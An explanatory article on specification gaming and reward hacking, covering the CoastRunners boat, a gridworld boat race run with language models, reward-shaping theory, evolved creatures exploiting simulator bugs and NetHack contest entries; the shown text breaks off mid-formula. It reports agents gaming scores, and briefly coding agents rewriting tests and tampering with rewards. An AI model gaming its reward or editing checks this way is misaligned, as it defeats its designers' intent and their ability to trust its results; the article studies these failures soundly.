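# Specification-gaming anecdotes as early evidence for Goodhart's law in AI

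## Objectives, proxies and the idea of specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In artificial intelligence the objective is usually a number, and a program searches for ways to raise it. Sometimes it finds one that the designers did not foresee and do not want. A boat in a racing game circles for points and never finishes the race. Simulated creatures meant to walk grow tall and fall over instead, because falling is fast. Researchers have told such stories since the 1990s. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with accidents and harm from AI systems, later cited them as early evidence for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

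*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised its bottom face, instead of learning the harder sequence of grasping the block, lifting it and setting it on the blue one.

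### How a program searches for a high score

Most of the early stories involve one of two kinds of optimizer. An optimizer is any process that searches for high-scoring solutions, and a stronger one finds higher-scoring or rarer solutions.

Evolutionary algorithms copy the logic of animal breeding, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The program starts with a population of candidate solutions, each a data structure such as a list of numbers that controls a legged robot's gait. It scores every candidate with a fitness function, which for the robot might be the distance it covers before it falls. The program copies the high scorers and discards the low scorers, then makes small random changes to the copies and scores the new generation. It often repeats this cycle many times. The algorithm selects the robots on distance alone, whereas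 a horse breeder who selects for speed can still reject a fast animal for a reason that was never written into a rule.

Reinforcement learning usually works with a single learner, the agent, which acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state, takes an action and gets a number from the reward function, the rule that gives it its numerical feedback. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely, and the agent acts again under the new policy. What counts is the total over time, the return:

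G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take a household robot that should put a mug in the sink, an example from Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). It might earn reward for each action that brings the mug closer and lose reward for breaking it. Paying for each step closer is reward shaping: adding rewards for partial progress so that a task becomes easier to learn. Without it, a robot that begins by moving at random might never get a mug into a sink, and would have no success to learn from. But the extra rewards can also change which behaviour scores highest, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, and the circling boat is their example of such an exploit. (An exploit is a particular way of scoring highly that the designers did not intend.)

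Neither kind of search guarantees the best solution. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) uses "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards higher scores, and notes that better search can change behaviour abruptly. In Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated running task, one method found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

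### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Fitness functions and reward functions are proxies, measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want. Specification gaming occurs when the search finds a solution that rates high on the coded score (V) but low on what the designers want (U). In the Lego task, V is the height of a block's face and U is a red block resting on a blue one. An arm that flails without moving the block has low U, but this is ordinary failure rather than specification gaming because V is also low.

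Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For an optimizer, the regularity is the correlation between U and V. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this correlation can break down. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates them with examples from basketball, but swaps U and V.

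In the regressional case, the proxy V is the goal U plus noise, so selecting the highest V also selects a lot of noise. Height helps at basketball, for example, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than a star who is six feet three. In the extremal case, the correlation holds over the ordinary range but fails far outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal case, someone raises V in a way that doesn't affect U, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow. The adversarial case requires other people with their own aims, such as hopeful players who lie about their height. Most gaming by evolved creatures and game-playing agents looks extremal, because the search reaches solutions quite unlike those the designer had in mind when the score seemed a good one.

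El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Roughly, if very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, the top-scoring solutions tend to have large gaps, and raising the measure can worsen performance on the goal.

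A formal definition of gaming also has to settle how low a low U must be. Skalse and colleagues avoid the threshold by comparing policies in pairs. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, that it ranks the wrong way round:

V(π₁) > V(π₂) and U(π₁) < U(π₂).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy V assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic gives V = 1 and a true value of U = 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives V = 0 and U = 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the first plan above the second, although the second is worth more to the owner. If the proxy assigns 1 to both the attic and the bedroom, U and V don't rank any two of the robot's eight possible plans in opposite orders. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also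 choose at random, U and V always rank some pair in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies alike or one of them rates all policies equal.

The theorem concerns which policies exist and leaves open whether a real search ever finds the bad one. The anecdotes help answer that question, because in each of them a search found a bad policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a case as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy yields a policy with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. In the older stories, the natural baseline is different. An evolutionary run usually starts from random candidates, and a random body walks no better than one that topples over. The toppling creatures therefore have no less true reward than that baseline, so they illustrate at most the weak form of Goodhart's law.

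### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly call specification gaming "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) did much to popularize the term, and later papers cite it for that term. It lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make new messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them up.

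Amodei and colleagues give six sources of reward hacking, and Goodhart's law is only one of them. They illustrate the law with a designer who notices that successful cleaning goes along with bleach use and rewards a robot for using bleach, so the robot pours it down the drain. Other sources include the robot's partial view of the world and the bugs that multiply as systems grow complicated. Anyone who cites all reward hacking as evidence for Goodhart's law is therefore using the law in a broader sense than theirs, though the broader sense has become common. They also suggest that bad objectives have general causes, and are not just individual designers' lapses, because cases appear across unrelated domains.

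One source on the list, environmental embedding, raises a different problem. A physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent that can act on the world could in principle act on that device.

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has kept a public spreadsheet of examples (the master list) since April 2018, distinguishes reward gaming, in which the designer has written the wrong reward function, from reward tampering, in which the function's implementation has a bug or sits in the environment where the agent can reach it. She counts the circling boat as gaming, since the score was the wrong thing to reward, and an agent that found a bug worth millions of points in the Atari game Q*bert as tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which makes a similar distinction, suggests a more accurate reward model to prevent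 gaming and more secure software and hardware to prevent tampering.

In practice, specification gaming is hard to separate from reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves "tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, such as on the code that computes the reward or the information that code receives. Krakovna is one of the paper's four authors, but her Q*bert case probably does not qualify, because the agent exploited a bug only by playing the game. The 2020 DeepMind overview, of which she is the first author, classes simulator bugs as false assumptions about the task and treats tampering as a separate challenge.

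Skalse and colleagues give a reason why reward tampering may be hard to distinguish from a flaw in the reward's design. If the description of the environment covers the sensors and the memory that holds the reward, a reward function could in principle penalize interfering with them, so any successful tampering would also reflect a design flaw. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues where the two overlap, a traffic system can please its users by giving useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

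By 2026 the terms had largely merged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats reward hacking, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or closely related terms. The evidence had changed too. Around the start of 2020, Krakovna knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of its reward channel, but the 2026 survey lists rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the typical exploits of agents that write code and use tools.

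### Surprises, exploits and anecdotes

An unexpected solution is not always specification gaming. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that was so unconventional that some players suspected an operator's error. The move was pivotal to winning. The coded score rewarded winning and the designers wanted to win, so U was as high as V. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to distinguish them. They add that even the flipped block is a good sign to someone who is only testing learning algorithms, since the algorithm found the reward.

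Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on U, while surprise, as Lehman and colleagues stress, depends on the observer. But U often exists only in the designer's head, and designers discover parts of it when a solution violates them. Few people would think to specify that a stacked block should be the right way up before a robot had flipped one. Krakovna, who calls the category somewhat vague in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes clear hacks in the master list and leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal. Every entry involves a judgement about what somebody intended.

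Most of the entries are also anecdotes, meaning reports of a single case, usually by the experimenter, with no count of the cases in which nothing similar happened. Even a true report, published with video, code and a full explanation of the exploit, is an anecdote if nobody knows how many similar experiments ran without an exploit. A single sound case proves that a search can end in high V and low U, but estimating how often this happens also requires knowing how many searches were run.

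The stories and the writing about them span three decades. Karl Sims, who published his work on evolved virtual creatures in 1994, hoped for walkers but at first got bodies that fell over. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation. Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, and that December OpenAI described the boat from the game CoastRunners in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Two collections followed in 2018. Lehman and colleagues gathered anecdotes from evolutionary computation, which the journal *Artificial Life* printed in 2020, and Krakovna started a master list with 30 examples. The list had about 60 by April 2020, when DeepMind's overview appeared. In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, Lehman and Clune, published *AI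 Finds A Way*, a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning.

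## The CoastRunners boat and rewards that can be collected repeatedly

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case for OpenAI in December 2016, had assumed that a high score would go along with finishing the race. OpenAI included the game on that assumption in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement-learning systems play racing games.

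The agent trained on the score found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

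The account is a short blog post, and it lacks much of what a reader would need to judge the result. OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm or give the length of training. Nor does it give the number of training runs, so nobody can tell from the post whether every run ended in the lagoon or only one did. It also leaves out how many people played, how practised they were, and whether anyone had told them to go for points. Someone who is trying to win the race will pass up points that the agent was trained to collect, so the 20 percent figure may partly compare two different aims. (Some later retellings fill these gaps, not always correctly.)

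OpenAI proposed three remedies but did not report testing any of them on the boat. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, and it would then try to complete the course because nearly all humans would. People could also rate the agent's episodes or share control with it, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, in which finishing a race matters because it usually does in those games. Clark and Amodei saw problems with this last idea, since an agent used to games in which leaving the road has minor consequences might carry that lesson into a setting where the consequences are severe.

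### When circling pays better than finishing

How the lagoon compares with the race depends partly on how heavily the learner discounts later rewards. The following example is invented, and its numbers do not come from the game. Suppose each target is worth 1 point. Finishing the race takes 60 seconds, collects 25 evenly spaced targets (one every 2.4 seconds) and ends the episode. Circling in the lagoon yields 3 targets at the end of every 10 seconds, forever. If γ is the discount factor per second, the two plans are worth

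finishing = γ^2.4 + γ^4.8 + … + γ^60

circling = 3γ^10 + 3γ^20 + 3γ^30 + … = 3γ^10 / (1 − γ^10).

| Discount factor per second | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.99 | 18.5 | 28.4 |
| 0.999 | 24.2 | 298.4 |

Racing earns more points than looping in the first minute, 25 against 18. With a discount factor of 0.97, a point that arrives a minute from now counts for only 16 percent of its full value, so the learner loses little when the episode ends at the finish line. With 0.99, the same point counts for 55 percent, and the endless supply of points in the lagoon outweighs the faster start. The two plans are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.982. Above that, the learner prefers the loop, and the loop's advantage grows as the discount factor rises.

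The rule for ending an episode matters just as much. With the same targets and points, racing would be the better strategy at any discount factor if the designers stopped every episode after 60 seconds. It would also be the better strategy if crossing the finish line immediately started a new race, because the boat could keep collecting targets at the faster rate.

An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. For racing to be the better plan, the bonus would have to be worth about 18 targets with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 291 with 0.999. A designer who tested a bonus worth 50 targets on a learner with the lower discount factor would think the problem was solved, but it would return in a learner with the higher one.

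OpenAI published neither the discount factor nor the rule for ending episodes, so nobody can redo this calculation for the real boat. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had lacked a lagoon. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is plausible, and it means a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together.

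### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

In a 2020 DeepMind overview, Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward and attribute the boat's circling to that reward not being "potential-based". This condition comes from a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, and it distinguishes bonuses that an agent can accumulate by repeating the same actions from those it cannot.

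*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, begins with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, every step loses 1, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a bicycle that goes forward and then back gains 1 point. It can repeat this indefinitely and eventually earn more than the goal is worth.

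Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step forward still earns the extra 3 points, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, just as it did before the designer added any bonuses.

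The same cancellation happens on any route that returns to its starting point. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and back to s₀ collects bonuses of

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0,

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With discounting, a single loop need not come to exactly zero, but the bonuses over an endless run still cancel down to one term:

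F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀).

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero.) Klassen points out that because the shift applies to all policies, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. This matters because training often stops short of the optimum.

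Reappearing targets cannot satisfy this condition. After one circuit of the lagoon, the boat is back where it began, with the same three targets in place and 3 more points. A potential-based bonus would have added up to zero over that circuit, so no choice of Φ can reproduce the game's scoring. If the targets had stayed down, the boat would have returned to an empty lagoon, which is a different state, and a second circuit would have earned nothing. The score might still have distorted the race, since a boat can go out of its way for a target, but each detour would have earned points only once.

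A potential-based bonus for a boat race could use the share of the course completed, so that the boat gains points as it advances and loses them when it drifts back. This bonus alone would not have been enough for CoastRunners. The theorem guarantees that the bonus preserves the best policies under the existing reward, which helps only if that reward is already right, and according to OpenAI's description the game did not directly reward progress around the course. With only the potential-based bonus and no reward for finishing, every policy would have had the same return, and the agent would have had no incentive to race. "Shaping reward" is therefore a little loose as a term for the targets, since there may have been no correct reward for them to shape.

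Choosing a good potential is also difficult. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if Φ(s) equals the return that the best policy would earn from s, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. A rough estimate can be used instead. In one of the grid experiments on the slides, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 gives a fair estimate of the steps remaining. The experimenters used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

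### The boat race on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a small set of test environments for safety problems, includes a boat race that is a much simpler version of the problem and that anyone can run. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares have arrows that point clockwise. The agent gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point at every step. A separate performance function, hidden from the agent, counts its clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement over 100 steps.

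A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. An agent that steps on and off a single arrow square earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps. Both plans average half a point per step, but the second never completes a lap. In CoastRunners, the lagoon exploit scored more than honest racing, whereas this exploit only ties with it. The score is still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because a boat that races but makes a few mistakes scores less than one that steps back and forth without any.

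Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. The reward doesn't explain that preference, since perfect laps would have earned as much. Perhaps a two-step habit is easier to learn than an eight-step circuit. Both algorithms needed a good deal of tuning to score well on the grids.

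Other work has reproduced the result. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed ten agents that drive properly and trained them on the true return, because an agent trained on the visible reward alone discovers the exploit by itself. The paper also found a limit to fixing the problem by making agents short-sighted. An agent that discounts future rewards too heavily gives no value to the next arrow square while it is still some moves away, so it never learns to drive the circuit.

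Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grid into text and gave it to language models without describing the goal or the reward. Each episode lasted 50 steps, which allowed a maximum visible reward of about 25 points. In an episode that they reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, and continued after remarking that it was oscillating. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour an exploit, but the model averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, against 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. With a score that low, the behaviour looks more like ordinary failure than specification gaming.

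Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence. They trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on the visible reward. The models did poorly on both measures before training. Afterward, models of every size stepped back and forth on one arrow square. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward and ended with hidden performance near zero, though the largest model's run stopped before it had fully converged.

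Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, with the models settling on the nearest reward before ever trying a lap. That may explain how the behavior starts, but under the original grid's scoring, a perfect lap earns no more than stepping back and forth, so the reward would not have favored laps even if a model had tried them.

### A bicycle, regenerating shields and a dungeon

The bicycle on Klassen's slides has a counterpart in an actual experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as Klassen quotes them, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point,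 because it was rewarded on each circle for the stretch that led towards the goal. A matching penalty for moving away would have cancelled that reward.

Teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II also learned to collect the same reward repeatedly. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped to build a test of teamwork based on the game, gave Dharna and colleagues a first-hand account. He and his co-workers rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shield points. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, slowly regrow their shields. The agents learned not to destroy such a unit when they could, but to let its shields recover and then damage them again. A potential would have helped here too. If the agents lost a point for every shield point that grew back, a cycle of damage and recovery would earn them no net reward. Samvelyan gives no figures for how often the agents did this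 or how much reward it earned them.

The NetHack Challenge of 2021 often appears alongside these cases, but it differs from them importantly. NetHack is a dungeon game first released in 1987. To win, a player has to go down about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Programs win so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's own score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or reach deeper levels. The Challenge ranked its entries by number of wins and then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

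*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest whose organizers had reasons to think the score was a fair substitute for progress in the game. Human games that end in a win average 6.98 million points, while the best entry had a median of 5,300. The organizers knew the correlation had exceptions, since some experts try to win with as few points as possible. During the Challenge, they saw many teams raise their scores at the expense of going deeper. Some entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, where weak characters are safer from dangerous monsters but can easily run out of food. Others ended their games early once they had passed a certain score.

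According to Hambro and colleagues, the top three places went to programs that people had written by hand, so Dharna and colleagues' statement that many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels and kill monsters there is misleading for the best entries. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). That could just as well be sensible preparation. The best entry in the neural network track does seem to have confined itself to the first level, but it used its trained network only for fighting and followed rules written by its team for exploration. The optimizing behind the top entries was therefore done largely by the contestants, who had read the ranking rules, which makes the case good evidence for Goodhart's law but rather weak evidence about learning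 algorithms.

Researchers have since kept the score for training but no longer judge the results by it alone. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on changes in the NetHack score and reports a separate measure of progress towards winning, because the two do not always match. Agents have also exploited other replacements for the score, and one later agent faked success by making its character hallucinate.

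### Whether only the choice of reward was at fault

One can object that the agent did not malfunction. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets, and the agent played very well by that measure, collecting more points than the human players did. On this view, the researchers merely picked the wrong number to maximize. Leike and colleagues anticipate the same complaint about their grid, asking how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not as good a way to earn reward as driving around the track.

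The objection is right about the learning algorithms. In CoastRunners, in StarCraft and on the bicycle, training raised the number that people had chosen, as intended. A better algorithm of the same kind would probably have found the lagoon sooner. Leike and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their agents are not at fault for performing poorly on the hidden measure, since nobody designed the algorithms with these problems in mind. They pose the problems anyway because objectives may well contain mistakes, so they want a different kind of agent, one that follows an objective in spirit rather than to the letter.

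There is some evidence that such an agent is possible. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps without being told to, apparently because it inferred the track's purpose from the picture of it. Çağatan and Zhao also told a sister model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. The instruction raised its hidden performance from −9.1 to 22.0 but did not replace the ability to carry it out, since this was still less than half the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told.

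The claim that *only* the choice of reward was at fault is harder to defend if it means that the choice was careless and a competent person would have avoided it. OpenAI's researchers used a score that the game's makers had written for people, and it works for people because they already know what a race is. No one could have found the flaw by reading the scoring rule alone, because the flaw also depended on the lagoon and the timing of the targets, and perhaps on the discount factor and the end of the episode. Rewarding damage to the enemy in StarCraft was equally reasonable on paper, but it stops being sensible when the enemy can heal.

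Specialists make such mistakes regularly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of them. The checks examine only the reward functions, so they don't show how often trained agents exploit the flaws. But the results suggest that ordinary expert care is not enough to keep flaws out.

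A defender of the objection could reply that these mistakes were easy to correct, at least in the games. The StarCraft designers patched the shield exploit, and Randløv and Alstrøm later got their bicycle to the goal. But in both cases the researchers knew what success looked like and noticed that they weren't getting it. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that copes badly with changed conditions usually loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, whereas a faulty reward function gives an agent no incentive to correct the fault. Someone who is not relying on the score has to notice it.

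## Evolved creatures and circuits that exploited the measure or the physics

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual animals made of connected blocks, whose bodies and control systems changed together over generations. He scored land creatures on their average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions, but the first land creatures were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents the successful swimmers, walkers and jumpers, and links to a video of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

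The simulated gravity worked properly in that case, but the score counted falling as travel. Other creatures of his scored well because the simulated physics had errors. A designer can try to find flaws in the score by thinking about it, but errors in the physics are in code that the designer believes is correct. Most of the cases below come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked experimenters for first-hand accounts, and a few also have their own papers.

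### Tall bodies and somersaults

Falling scored so well because a tall body can cover ground just by tipping over. If a thin, rigid column tips over around its foot without sliding, its centre moves sideways by half its height. Over ten seconds, a column 2 metres tall therefore averages 0.1 metres per second, and one 4 metres tall averages 0.2. (These heights are invented.) The column needs no joints, muscles or timing. Every small increase in height also adds a little to the score, so a search that works by small changes can easily move towards ever taller bodies. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted as they landed, which kept their forward speed up for longer.

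Sims fixed this by letting each body collapse before scoring began, running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. After that he got creatures that shuffled, crawled, hopped and inched along. Falling reappeared in a contest he built the same year, in which two creatures competed for control of a cube. He relaxed the bodies beforehand and made taller creatures start further back, but some still reached the cube by stretching out and falling forward onto it. This is hardly gaming, though, since reaching the cube was the point of the contest.

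Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump as high as possible. He first scored each one on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced real jumpers, which were about 15 centimetres tall and rose about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If weight is spread evenly through the body, a 15-centimetre jumper lifts its centre of gravity to about 14.5 centimetres, while a motionless 30-centimetre tower scores higher because its centre of gravity is already at 15 centimetres.

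So Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block stayed where it was. In the next results, some creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as well as before. When the experimenters watched them, they found that the creatures weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks as a head on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so its height was the score.

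Sims had used a slightly different measure for jumping, the height of whichever part is lowest at the moment of measurement. Both measures give the same result for a creature that stays upright, but the pole would probably have scored poorly under Sims's, since its head becomes the lowest part as soon as it turns over.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, using ordinary PCs and a commercial physics engine. They found that even a score for moving forwards was surprisingly hard to get right. When they measured how far a swimmer's centre of mass travelled during the test, they often got creatures that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. Others started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without really taking the creature anywhere. One alternative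 they tried was to score each creature by the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least.

The one-push swimmers are a less clear example of specification gaming than they seem, because the measure did rank real swimming above drifting. A creature that kept pushing would have swum further and scored higher. But a single push beat nearly everything else in the first generations, and once one-push creatures filled the population, small mutations rarely led to anything better. A stronger search might have found better swimmers. Sims had dealt with the same problem by giving more weight to speed near the end of the test. Taylor and Massey found that this helped, but their populations still got stuck fairly often. They also suspected that longer tests would have favoured repeated pushes, but longer tests needed more computing time, and no test could guarantee that a creature would keep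 swimming afterwards.

The researchers thought a detailed enough score could presumably catch every unwanted behaviour. But they wanted to get creatures from a high-level description of the task, and writing such a score would have defeated that purpose. Simple scores did sometimes work, and many runs produced good snake-like swimmers.

In two other cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection, the researchers had left out a requirement that any specialist would have taken for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a design for an optical system that outperformed two earlier families of solutions by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer and his co-workers tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored candidate layouts by a standard criterion in geology.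 They were delighted with the scores until an expert looked at the layouts and found chaotic heaps of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data could have accepted.

### Energy from errors in the simulator

Sims's first swimmers moved through the water at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. The cause was the way his program calculated motion. A simulator advances in small steps of time, and Euler's method, which Sims used at first, treats velocity and force as constant within each step. Consider a body part that swings on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second). After a step of length Δt, Euler's method gives

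x′ = x + vΔt and v′ = v − ω²xΔt.

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + ω²Δt²)(v² + ω²x²).

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy, but the simulated spring gains energy at every step, and much faster when it moves quickly. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that swings once in ten seconds gains about 0.4 percent in energy per second. At five swings per second, the energy grows about 12,000-fold in one second. Sims's creatures had muscles and water resistance, so the formula does not describe them exactly, but it shows why rapid twitching could propel a body when slow movements caused no visible problem.

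The creatures Sims evolved for jumping exploited another error, in the collision code. If a creature struck the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the program threw it into the air. Sims fixed both errors. The system he published in 1994 used a more accurate method that estimates its error and adjusts its step size, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

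Other researchers had the same problem even with better software. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the collision and pushed them out. These pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, changed how the steps were calculated, and added damping on contact with the ground. In Taylor and Massey's simulations, some creatures moved so violently that the physics engine could not simulate them accurately, and their parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped any simulation that produced too many.

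In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake planes as they landed on an aircraft carrier. Each plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly without harming the aircraft, the equipment or the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, so he became suspicious when it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, but when he checked the simulator he found that the controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store. A number that exceeds its storage space can roll over to zero, like a car's odometer, and a force of zero implies no strain on anything, so the controllers got perfect scores even though they would have been disastrous on a real ship. Lehman and colleagues do not explain how a plane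 under no force came to a stop. Presumably the overflow affected only part of the calculation.

Feldt (1998) tested eighty evolved controllers for the same kind of system on 10,000 cases to study whether different versions of a program fail in different situations. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn what its requirements imply. According to Lehman and colleagues, the overflow helped inspire his later ideas about using evolution to find bugs.

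William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find something new that resembled a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the fitness function rewarded low energy according to that model. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space.

Lehman and colleagues do not name the model, but a formula that physicists commonly use for the energy of two atoms at distance r shows how such a thing can happen:

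E(r) = A·exp(−Br) − C/r⁶.

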